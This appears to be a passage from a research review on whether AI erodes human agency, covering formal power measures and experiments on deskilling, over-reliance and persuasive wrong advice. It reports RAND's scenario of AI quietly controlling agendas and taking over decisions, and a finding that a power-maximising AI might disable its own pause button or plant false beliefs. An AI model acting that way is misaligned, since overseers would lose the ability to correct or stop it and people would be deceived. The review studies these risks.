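An economic model described by MIT includes learning, which Oberman leaves out. In the model, accurate AI gives people less reason to learn things for themselves, and because their learning also maintains the knowledge everyone shares, that shared knowledge shrinks. Moderately accurate AI can still leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off. If the model is right, improving the advice could make this loss of knowledge more serious. The result depends on the model's assumptions and doesn't show that any real community has lost knowledge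 this way.

Oberman's model also doesn't account for changes in a person's goals. If months of advice led the person to prefer B, the model would still use her original preference for A. That keeps people from seeming freer because they want less, but the model can't distinguish manipulation from an ordinary change of mind.

The model also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans. A driver told to turn left might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. An officer might disagree with a recommendation but learn from it that she should look at the claimant's rent. Oberman shows that such a person can guarantee at least as much as the model implies, so the model may overstate her loss.

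Oberman finds that capping e from outside limits how much of the guarantee she can lose. In the example with a 95% weight, wiping the advisor's influence every 15 rounds removes the incentive to build reliance. Neither measure undoes harm already done. Checking her reliance only when she first gets the advisor provides no lasting protection, because later messages can raise it.

### Who can decide in a group

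Many decisions about AI belong to committees, boards and parliaments, so a model of one person and one advisor is not enough. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions.

Their model is based on *decisive coalitions*, groups that get their way whenever their members agree. On a five-person committee that decides by majority, any group of three or more is decisive, which makes 16 decisive coalitions. The ten groups of three are *minimal* because none could lose a member and still be decisive.

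Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways AI could reduce human influence, and the committee can serve as an example of each.

*Human disenfranchisement* means that fewer people take part in decisions. If the office automates the work of two members and leaves them off the committee, three people remain and any two of them can decide. The minimal coalitions shrink from three people to two, and their number falls from ten to three.

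*AI enfranchisement* means that AI systems gain decision-making power. If the office gives two of the five seats to AI systems, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three. Only one now consists entirely of people, so the three humans can overrule the AI systems only if they all agree. The coalitions stay the same size, so detecting this change requires looking at who is in them.

*AI agenda control* means that AI shapes which alternatives reach the people who decide. Suppose the committee must choose between keeping its current system, switching to another supplier, and going back to manual work. The five members rank the plans as follows:

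| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members | Keep | Switch | Manual |
| Two members | Switch | Manual | Keep |
| One member | Manual | Keep | Switch |

An AI system picks two of three plans for the ballot, and each of five members votes for the one she prefers. If the ballot offers keeping or switching, keeping wins by three votes to two. If it offers switching or manual work, switching wins by four to one. If it offers manual work or keeping, manual work wins by three to two. Any of the plans can win, depending on which two the system picks, and a majority of members votes for the winner each time.

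The metrics don't change if we apply them only to the vote. There are still ten minimal coalitions, each made up of three people. If we count the shortlist as part of the decision, every minimal coalition that can guarantee manual work consists of three people and the AI system, which has to put that plan on the ballot. The system can also block any plan by leaving it out.

So the metrics can detect agenda control only if the person doing the counting knows where the agenda comes from, which may be hard to know in practice. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the research, Boudreaux says this pathway would be practically invisible because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had excluded.

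People who only rubber-stamp recommendations raise a similar problem. Social choice theory normally defines decisiveness by the voting rule, regardless of how members make up their minds, so a member who approves every recommendation unread is as decisive as one who studies the file carefully. Suppose three of the five members always vote as an AI system recommends. Under the usual definition, people hold all the power, even though the AI system alone determines every outcome.

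This choice matters because Moon and Boudreaux identify a final state of lost human agency in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The same committee would be at one extreme or the other depending on whether we count the rubber-stampers. Their description alone would also fit an office where one human manager decides everything, or a committee that requires unanimity, since its only decisive coalition is the whole membership. We would need to know who belongs to the coalition before treating its existence as a warning about AI.

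Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. Together, these figures would help distinguish rubber-stamping from real review, which the override rate can't do alone. He says the final state might be permanent because the AI systems would have to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to take it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making.

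### Counting the goals people can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure power by the goals a person could reach, given what she knows and the mistakes she is likely to make. They want AI systems to use this measure as an objective, so that a system would try to increase people's power without having to guess what people want.

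For each possible goal, Heitzig and Potham estimate the probability that the person would achieve it if she tried. They raise each probability to an exponent greater than 1, add up the results and take the logarithm to base 2. The exponent gives more weight to reliable options than to gambles. They use an exponent of 2 in their simulation, as do the examples here.

Suppose you have one press of the eight-button remote, and each of the eight outcomes is a possible goal. If the buttons have labels, you can reach any goal with certainty. The sum is 8, and your power is 3 bits, the same as your empowerment. Without labels, you have a one in eight chance of reaching each goal. The sum is 8 × (1/8)² = 1/8, and your power is −3 bits, the lowest possible score for eight goals. Someone with one button labelled "rain" can reach one goal with certainty and none of the others, so she has 0 bits, which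 is more power than you have without labels but less than you have with them.

More options can also reduce a person's power if they make it harder to choose. Suppose each option serves a different goal, and a person is ten times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other single option. With two options, she picks correctly 91% of the time and has about 0.7 bits of power. With nine, she picks correctly only 56% of the time, but her power rises to about 1.5 bits because she can choose among more goals. With fifty, she picks correctly 17% of the time and her power falls to about 0.5 bits, which is less than with two. Her empowerment would still rise with each added option, reaching about 5.6 bits at fifty.

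The measure also reflects power lost through habit. Suppose the system recommends refusing a claim, and an officer confirms recommendations out of habit 90% of the time. In the other 10%, she thinks about the claim and does what she intends. She always succeeds if her goal is to refuse the claim, but only 10% of the time if her goal is to grant it. The sum is 1² + 0.1² = 1.01, so she has about 0.01 bits of power over the claim. An officer with the same two buttons but without the habit would have 1 bit.

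The measure doesn't detect dependence on an AI system that works. A claimant who can write a successful appeal only with a chatbot counts as fully able to appeal, so the measure can rise while people lose the ability to manage alone. Heitzig and Potham suggest correcting this by making the AI assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or even acting to reduce people's power.

How much the correction helps depends on the assumed chance of failure. Suppose an officer always reaches the right decision with the system, but her success rate without it has fallen from 90% to 20%. If we assume the system always works, her overall success rate is 100% both before and after the decline. If we assume a 10% chance of failure, her overall rate falls from 99% to 92%. An office worried about a complete withdrawal of the system would still need to look separately at her 20% success rate without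 it.

An AI system can even score highly while removing a formal option. Heitzig and Potham find that a system maximising their measure might disable its own pause button if it calculated that it was very good at empowering people. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them reach more goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalties for some of this behaviour, but using the measure in place of a list of protected rights would be unwise.

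They tested the approach in a small simulated grid, where a locked door stood between a person and the place she wanted to reach. In all five training runs, a robot that didn't know her goal learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. The measure can therefore produce helpful behaviour in a very simple world where the programmers supplied the model of the person, but the test doesn't show that anyone can calculate a real officer's power.

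For that, we would need to know how often she acts from habit and how well she chooses when she doesn't. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which develops a closely related measure, also takes a model of how people behave as given. If that model makes people seem more capable than they are, the measure will overestimate their power. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of human behavior.

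Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest a measure that might be easier to calculate from records of how people use a system. It is a minimum for how much information the results give about what people wanted. To calculate it, an evaluator would need to know what each person was trying to do, how often they succeeded, and how often the same results would have met a goal by chance. Suppose there are ten equally likely goals and each interaction achieves exactly one of them. The minimum is about 2 bits if people get what they wanted 80% of the time, and about 0.7 bits if they get it 50% of the time.

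But even a system that never gave people what they wanted would score about 0.15 bits, because its results would still rule something out. Any assessment therefore has to include the success rate, which only helps if the evaluator has correctly identified what people wanted. We also can't infer from a high success rate what people could do without the system.

The table compares how the five measures would treat the benefits office.

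| Measure | Would it fall? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | No, as long as the software carries out decisions | How many outcomes the officers' actions could produce |
| POWER | No, because it assumes perfect choices | How likely each possible goal is |
| Guaranteed value | Yes, if officers follow more of the advice | How often they would follow bad advice |
| Decisive coalitions | Only if the count includes who sets the agenda and who rubber-stamps | What counts as taking part in a decision |
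| Reachable goals | Yes for habit and mistakes, but not for dependence on a working AI system | How accurately the model describes the officers |

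## Experiments that remove the AI or make it give wrong advice

Whether the benefits office could manage without its AI system depends on how well the officers decide claims alone. Whether they can correct the system depends on how often they accept wrong advice, which is also the figure needed for Oberman's guaranteed value. Researchers have begun to measure both in people who use chatbots. In some experiments they give people an AI system and then take it away, and in others they make it give wrong answers.

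### Fractions without the chatbot

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, took the AI away in three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, researchers randomly assigned 354 people to an AI group or a control group and paid them a fixed amount to solve 15 fraction problems online. For the first 12 problems, the AI group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and the AI group did the last three problems alone. The control group worked alone throughout. Everyone could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

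On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and the control group 74%. The AI group also skipped more of them, 20% compared with 11%.

This experiment has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions at all, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group.

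A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose everyone removed was bad at fractions, and the AI group started with the same share of such people as the control group. About 44 of the 185 people left in the AI group would then be weak solvers whom the rule didn't remove. If they solved none of the final problems and everyone else did as well as the control group, the AI group would average about 56%, almost exactly its real score, even if AI did no harm. This is an extreme case, since weak solvers would probably have got something right, but the first experiment isn't strong evidence on its own.

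The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed the flaw. Everyone did three easy fraction problems before the AI appeared, and the researchers excluded those who got all three wrong. This time they lost about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions it had already seen, so that both groups had something taken away before the final test. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6. It was about the same among people who had solved all three easy problems: those with earlier AI help scored 78%, and those without it scored 85%.

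The third experiment tested reading with practice questions for the SAT, an American university entrance test. Participants read two short texts and chose how one text's author would respond to the other text.

| Experiment | People recruited | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 354 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
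| Fractions, with easy problems first | 667 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 201 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The difference in skipping in the second experiment was small enough to be chance. The other differences in the table were statistically significant.

The second and third experiments are fairly good evidence that briefly using a chatbot can leave people doing worse without it than people who never used it, but weaker evidence that anyone lost a skill. By the final test in the second experiment, the control group had worked through 14 fraction problems by hand, while a participant who copied every answer had worked through three. The AI group may have just missed the practice. Deskilling also includes people who missed the practice, such as the officers who joined the benefits office after it bought the system.

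### Giving up

A skipped problem counted as unsolved. In each of the three experiments, the AI group skipped more problems, and this difference was about half as large as the gap in problems solved. So perhaps half of the gap comes from people who didn't try, although some of them would have got the answer wrong anyway.

Someone who leaves a problem unsolved may have tried it and lacked the skill, or may have skipped it despite having the skill. Suppose a claimant can write a decent appeal but is used to a chatbot writing them. The chatbot is down on the last day before the deadline. She writes one paragraph, finds it slow and unpleasant, and stops. If we counted only completed letters, we would conclude that she can't write one, and we might offer her a writing course. An extra week or some encouragement would probably help more.

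It isn't clear whether she still has an option she can use. She has the knowledge and skill, and she would succeed if she kept going. But a right of appeal does little for people who reliably abandon their appeals halfway, and an assessment that tested only their skill wouldn't detect that they give up.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up. After a chatbot has answered in seconds, an ordinary problem may feel as if it is taking too long. And people who never work through a difficulty don't find out that they can. The experiments didn't test either explanation. People may also have given up because they were disappointed and had no financial reason to try. The AI group had just lost a helper that did all the work, and their payment was the same whether they tried or not. The comparison group lost only a sidebar of familiar solutions, which was a much smaller disappointment.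 A study could check this explanation by paying for correct answers in the final test. If the extra skipping disappeared, the participants could have done the problems all along.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the chatbot. The 61% who said they mainly got answers from it solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who asked for hints or explanations performed much like the control group, solving 76% and skipping 5%. The harm therefore seems to affect people who had the chatbot do the work.

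But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed from the start. They did about equally well on the three easy fractions, which is some evidence that they were similar, though three easy problems can't reveal small differences in skill. The remaining 12% of the AI group said they hadn't used the chatbot, so they had practised much as the control group had, yet they solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group. They were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, and the same may be true of the people who asked only for hints.

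Designers can affect how well people do without AI by choosing what kind of help it gives. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly 1,000 high-school students learning mathematics. One group practised with a chatbot that would supply answers, another with an AI tutor that pushed students to work on the problem themselves, and a third without AI. Practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. On a later exam that all the students took alone, those who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as the students without AI.

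The guided tutor more than doubled practice scores and prevented the harm, but it produced no detectable benefit on the exam. A school that judged either tool by its students' practice work would have badly overestimated what they had learned.

Help from AI can also improve how well people do on their own. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment in which 274 people received mathematics help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's help and by 1.85% with none. The difference between ChatGPT and the human tutors was too small to distinguish from chance. The help consisted of prepared hints and worked solutions, so participants couldn't tell a chatbot to finish the exercise.

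In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied how many points people lost when they asked an AI for help. The 124 participants solved puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone at first, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, then alone again. Each solved puzzle earned a point, and each request to the AI revealed the correct position of one object. The researchers randomly assigned participants to have no AI, to lose 0.1 points per request, or to lose 0.18 points per request.

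This randomised comparison found little evidence that easy help reduces learning. Between the first stage and the last, the number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive AI and 1.32 in the group with cheap AI. That is the order we would expect if easy help reduces learning, but the difference between cheap AI and no AI passed only a lenient statistical test. In the last stage the groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-AI group took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that never had AI.

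The study also compared participants who chose to ask for help with those who didn't. In the last stage, those who had asked placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. People who found the puzzles hard had more reason to ask, so we can't tell how much of this difference the AI caused. Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent more of the middle stage thinking before they asked for help improved more, whereas the number of requests made no difference. That fits the results on hints and answers, but again the participants chose how long to think.

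When Wu and colleagues used people's performance in the middle stage to predict how well they would do alone, the predictions were too high for those who had used AI and too low for those who hadn't. An office that uses current output to choose staff for emergency manual work might therefore choose the wrong people.

The evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) summarises an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Developers who were given AI knew less about the library afterwards. According to Wu and colleagues, some ways of working with the AI preserved learning, but the developers given AI were worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs. Developers need the last two skills to check AI-written code, so this loss would also widen the competence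 gap.

Trattner reports that in a study by Karny and colleagues (2024), AI helped participants with a task that required a series of decisions in a changing situation, and that afterwards they did neither detectably worse nor better alone. This doesn't prove that they lost no skill, but it does count against assuming that every kind of help weakens every skill.

### Losing the help and losing the skill

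If people do worse when the AI is removed, that doesn't by itself show that using it weakened their own abilities. Trattner separates two quantities. The *tool-removal cost* is how much worse people do now without the tool than with it. The *epistemic transfer effect* is how much earlier use of the tool changes what they can later do without it, compared with spending that time some other way. He calls it "epistemic" because his subject is checking whether claims are true. Glasses, for example, can have a high removal cost even if wearing them hasn't made anyone's eyesight worse.

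Suppose officers who trained with the benefits system decide 95% of claims correctly with it and 80% without it. Removing the system lowers their accuracy by 15 points, but that drop doesn't show whether training with it did any harm. To find out, we need to compare them with officers who trained by hand. If those officers also get 80% right without the system, training with it did no harm relative to training by hand. If they get 90% right, training with it lowered accuracy without the system by 10 points.

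Liu and colleagues compared two groups who both worked alone at the end, so their result concerns the effect of earlier chatbot use. Trattner would also want a delay before the test and new questions in it. Liu and colleagues gave the final test right after removing the chatbot, and someone who has lost the rhythm of calculating may regain it by the next morning. In both fraction experiments, one of the three final problems exactly repeated a practice problem. The control group had already worked on it by hand, so the test partly measured memory for that problem.

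A working paper by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), which Trattner also summarises, covers a much longer period, using records of 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores were higher but their closed-book exam scores were lower, and they later did worse in entrance exams. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the estimates depend on assumptions about how early and late adopters would otherwise have compared. But the students presumably cared about their entrance exams, so it is harder to attribute the result to a lack of effort.

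Participants spent about 15 minutes on Liu and colleagues' experiments and about an hour on the logic puzzles. That is long enough to miss some practice, but the benefits office lost its ability over five years. None of these experiments follows people for years to see whether they can still use an option. Evidence from working professionals covers longer periods but is mixed. Doctors found fewer growths in unassisted colonoscopies after AI was introduced, while customer-support agents kept some of their gains during AI outages.

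### Accepting wrong answers

An officer who decides claims well without AI may still accept a bad recommendation from it. In an experiment that Tsipursky describes, 758 professionals did realistic management consulting work, some of them with AI. On 18 tasks that suited the AI, those who had it completed more work, finished faster and gave better answers. On another problem, which the researchers chose because they expected the AI to get it wrong, people with AI were 19% less likely to reach the correct solution than those without it.

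The consultants used GPT-4, a model from 2023, and a current model might well solve that problem. The result is still relevant because many consultants could solve the problem unaided, so the AI must have led some of its users away from an answer they were able to find. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but users may be no better prepared for the ones that remain.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, controlled when the AI was wrong. They use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Their three experiments and a small additional online sample involved 1,372 people. Participants answered seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. A question of this type might ask how long six officers need to decide six claims if three officers need three hours to decide three. The tempting answer is six hours,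 and the correct one is three. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. Participants who had the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they consulted it, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. People without the chatbot answered 46% of all questions correctly. Those who had it correctly answered 71% of the questions where it was set to be right and 32% of those where it was set to be wrong. Having the chatbot also made people more confident, and their confidence didn't fall noticeably if they happened to get more wrong answers from it.

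The 80% figure overstates the harm, because these questions are hard and people often get them wrong by themselves. If those who consulted the chatbot would otherwise have done as well as the group without it, then out of 100 questions on which it gave them a wrong answer, they would have got about 46 right alone. They rejected its answer on only 20, so they got at most 20 right, at least 26 fewer than they would have alone. Those 26 are the clearest cases of over-reliance, since they would probably have got most of the other questions wrong anyway.

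Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a system that is usually right can be the best policy. Their participants didn't know that the chatbot would be wrong about half the time, and many had presumably used chatbots outside the laboratory that did much better on short puzzles. If they assumed this one was similar, it was reasonable to follow it. An officer whose system has been right all year could have the same good reason to follow it, and she could still be misled on the day a faulty update arrives.

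### Time, money and feedback

Giving people more time may do little to stop them from following wrong advice if they have no reason to use that time for checking. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, some had 30 seconds per question and others had no limit. Those with a time limit got fewer answers right overall, but they followed wrong advice no more often (72% of the time, compared with 75% for people with no limit). Similarly, the office's officers might accept the same recommendations even if they had an hour per claim.

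In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they were shown, still less than half, compared with 20% among people who got neither the bonus nor the feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, 92% against 88%, so they were telling good advice from bad rather than just becoming more suspicious.

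Because these participants got both money and feedback, the experiment can't show which one helped. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied feedback by itself. Their participants, all psychology students, first answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of these questions with an AI advisor, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, true or false. In the first four conversations, the advisor was always right for some students, right half the time for others, and always wrong for the rest. In the fifth, it argued against the student's own answer.

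In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, an advisor that had always been right persuaded them 95% of the time, and one that had always been wrong still persuaded them 61% of the time. In the second experiment, 128 students got no feedback. The advisor that had always been right persuaded 90% of them, and the one that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89%.

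These figures are less alarming than they look, because the last question was always one the student felt very unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched answers by chance. A student who has no idea of the answer can also do little to check the advisor's argument, so many of these cases are closer to a competence gap than to over-reliance.

The third experiment, with 420 students, is a better test of over-reliance. The fifth conversation was about the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. Jones and colleagues also randomly assigned students to get feedback or not. The table gives the share of students who abandoned their correct answer after a conversation.

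| The advisor's first four answers | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the advisor's record made no reliable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. Nearly half of the students switched from a correct answer to follow an advisor that had just been wrong four times, even though they had been 95% sure of their answer on average. With feedback, only 21% did. So feedback can help a lot without any payment for correct answers, at least when it is immediate and unambiguous.

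But feedback also made students more likely to be misled by a good advisor the one time it was wrong. Students who had seen it proved right four times gave up their correct answer 67% of the time. It is reasonable to trust an advisor with a perfect record, but that trust makes its first mistake hard to catch. An office with an excellent system could therefore expect its officers to do badly in a seeded-error test, even if they pay close attention to how the system performs.

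The students may have known less than their confidence suggested. Across all 30 questions they did no better than guessing, so some of them were probably sure of a correct answer for bad reasons, and a fluent argument could easily unsettle them. An officer with ten years of experience might resist such an argument longer.

In the third experiment, 42% of students who had a conversation with the advisor followed its wrong advice, compared with 17% of those who only saw a message stating that the wrong answer was correct. If the benefits office added a chat window so that officers could question recommendations, and the system defended its mistakes well, officers might correct fewer of them. This is a guess from an extreme case, because the advisor in the experiment was allowed to lie and most office software isn't. In a fourth experiment, people accepted the answers of AI advisors 83% of the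 time and those of human advisors 65% of the time.

In Oberman's model, people start out independent and come to rely on an advisor as they use it. Jones and colleagues found that students' reliance was high from the first conversation and fell only when they had evidence that the advisor was wrong. These findings don't strictly conflict with the model, because five conversations of about a minute each can't show what happens over months. But a safeguard that depends on people being wary of a new system could fail on the first day.

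The stakes in these experiments, such as an answer about physics or a 20-cent bonus, were much lower than a family's income. Officers might be more careful than the participants because they know what a wrong refusal does to a household, or less careful because they have a hundred claims to decide in a week and a refusal doesn't affect them personally. Experiments with such low stakes don't show which is more likely.

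Feedback is also slower and less reliable in real offices than in the laboratory. The students who resisted bad advice learned the correct answer within moments of deciding. An officer who wrongly confirms a refusal may hear about it months later, if the claimant appeals and wins and somebody tells her. If the claimant doesn't appeal, the officer hears nothing, and the case looks to her like another one the system got right.

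## Professionals working without AI: outages, bans and withdrawals

Technical failures, government bans and scheduled days without the software can leave people to do their ordinary work without AI. Unlike the participants in most experiments, they have real patients, customers and deadlines. They can also ask a colleague, work late, or postpone the task until the AI is back. These interruptions are therefore closer than most experiments to what the benefits office would face if it cancelled its contract.

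Sudden losses of access to AI also help researchers avoid a common problem in studying new tools. Early users may be more skilled or motivated than other people, which makes it hard to isolate the tool's effect. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Code* that a sudden loss of access affects everyone at the same time, so this problem largely disappears.

Trattner's distinction between the effect of removing a tool and the effect of having used it applies here too. People can do worse when the AI fails without having lost any ability, so it helps to know how well they worked before they had the AI.

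### Doctors who found less without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. A higher share is associated with better cancer prevention.

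Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with examinations done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its arrival, while the doctors got used to it. All 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

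Before they had the software, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. After its introduction, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations done without it, or 22.4%. If the software caused this drop, about one patient in 17 had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier.

The study has no comparison group of centres that never received the software, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. One important change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI.

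The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people tend to have fewer adenomas, but more of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas than women. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age group and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower among the later patients. But they could adjust only for differences they had recorded, and they didn't know the reason for the examination for more than a third of the patients.

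In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) considers remaining differences between the patients a major concern. She also notes that the study has no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Doctors hurrying to get through a waiting list might have found less for that reason alone. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds the season as a possible explanation. Budzyń and colleagues themselves point out that detection fell furthest at the two centres with the highest rates beforehand. Some of that fall could be chance, since unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

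The results of the examinations with AI are also puzzling. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. In a previous trial, the same software had raised detection by about a fifth, so we would expect a rate of around 34% if neither the doctors nor the patients had changed. The doctors may have become less careful even when the software was on, which would be worse than the main result suggests. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, which could explain part or all of the main result. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right.

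### Later colonoscopy studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. (Polyps are growths of any kind, including adenomas.)

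| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI, and this was the only statistically significant change. Their apparent lasting gain, to 36.3% at the end, mostly disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors in this group who had found polyps least often at the start did only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in the last stage, which raised the average.

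This is weaker evidence against lasting deskilling than it first appears. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The software also gave these doctors no measurable help, so they may never have relied on it, in which case losing it would have had little effect.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason for the different results. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians stopped using it completely. An effect that appears during regular use might fade afterwards. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while software was marking polyps for them. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the mark might search less actively on other days too. She would still have her skill but no longer apply it fully, which is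 closer to over-reliance.

If this explanation is right, a benefits office that switched its system off every Friday could underestimate how well its officers can work without it, because they might do worse on those Fridays than they would after a month without the system.

However, a three-year study at a Japanese centre counts against it. The centre installed the software in half of its examination rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection in the other rooms didn't decline, and that doctors who started with high detection rates improved there. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may get better over three years for unrelated reasons, which could hide some harm from the software.

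The Japanese results also raise doubts about the measure itself. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter responding to the study, points out that examinations without AI found significantly more large adenomas and detected invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found hardly changed, at 6.2 per 100 examinations before and 6.3 after. Doctors found only about 90 in total, so the study could have missed a moderate decline, but it gives no sign that they overlooked more of these growths.

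Even if the software causes some deskilling, taking it away could also harm patients. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, in which doctors at every skill level found more adenomas with AI. A hospital that switches the software off to keep its doctors in practice may therefore miss some adenomas while it is off.

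### Why support agents kept some of their gains

The best evidence that people can keep what they gain from AI comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant at different times. The assistant suggested what to write to customers, and agents resolved 15% more issues per hour with it on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and did better work, while the most skilled became only slightly faster and the quality of their work declined a little.

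During unexpected outages of the AI assistant, agents still did better than they had before they first received it. According to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), those who had used it more and followed its suggestions more closely kept the most improvement.

This is almost the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found in their fractions experiment, where people who mainly got answers from a chatbot did worst without it. The agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, so those who followed them closely may also have been keener to learn. But there are several reasons why an agent might learn from a suggested reply when a doctor learns little from a mark on a screen.

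An AI-suggested reply gives a customer service agent an example of good work. She reads it, sends it, and sees whether it calms the customer down. When a similar complaint arrives during an outage, she can write something like it from memory. In a colonoscopy, the AI's mark shows a doctor where one polyp is, but it doesn't teach her how to search for the next one. The doctor also gets much less feedback than the agent, because a customer with an unsolved problem will usually complain at once, whereas a patient with a missed adenoma goes home unaware of it.

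The two groups also differed in experience. Many of the agents still had a lot to learn, while the Polish doctors had 28 years of experience and therefore more skill to lose. But inexperience doesn't guarantee a lasting benefit, since the less experienced Norwegian doctors improved with AI and didn't clearly keep the improvement.

Even agents who keep some of their gains during an outage may become dependent on AI. Suppose an agent resolved two issues an hour before she had the assistant, and now resolves three with it and two and a half without it. She has become better at working alone. But everyone can resolve three with the assistant, and if her manager makes that the new target, she can no longer do her job acceptably without AI, because the target has risen more than her own skill.

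### How much less people produce

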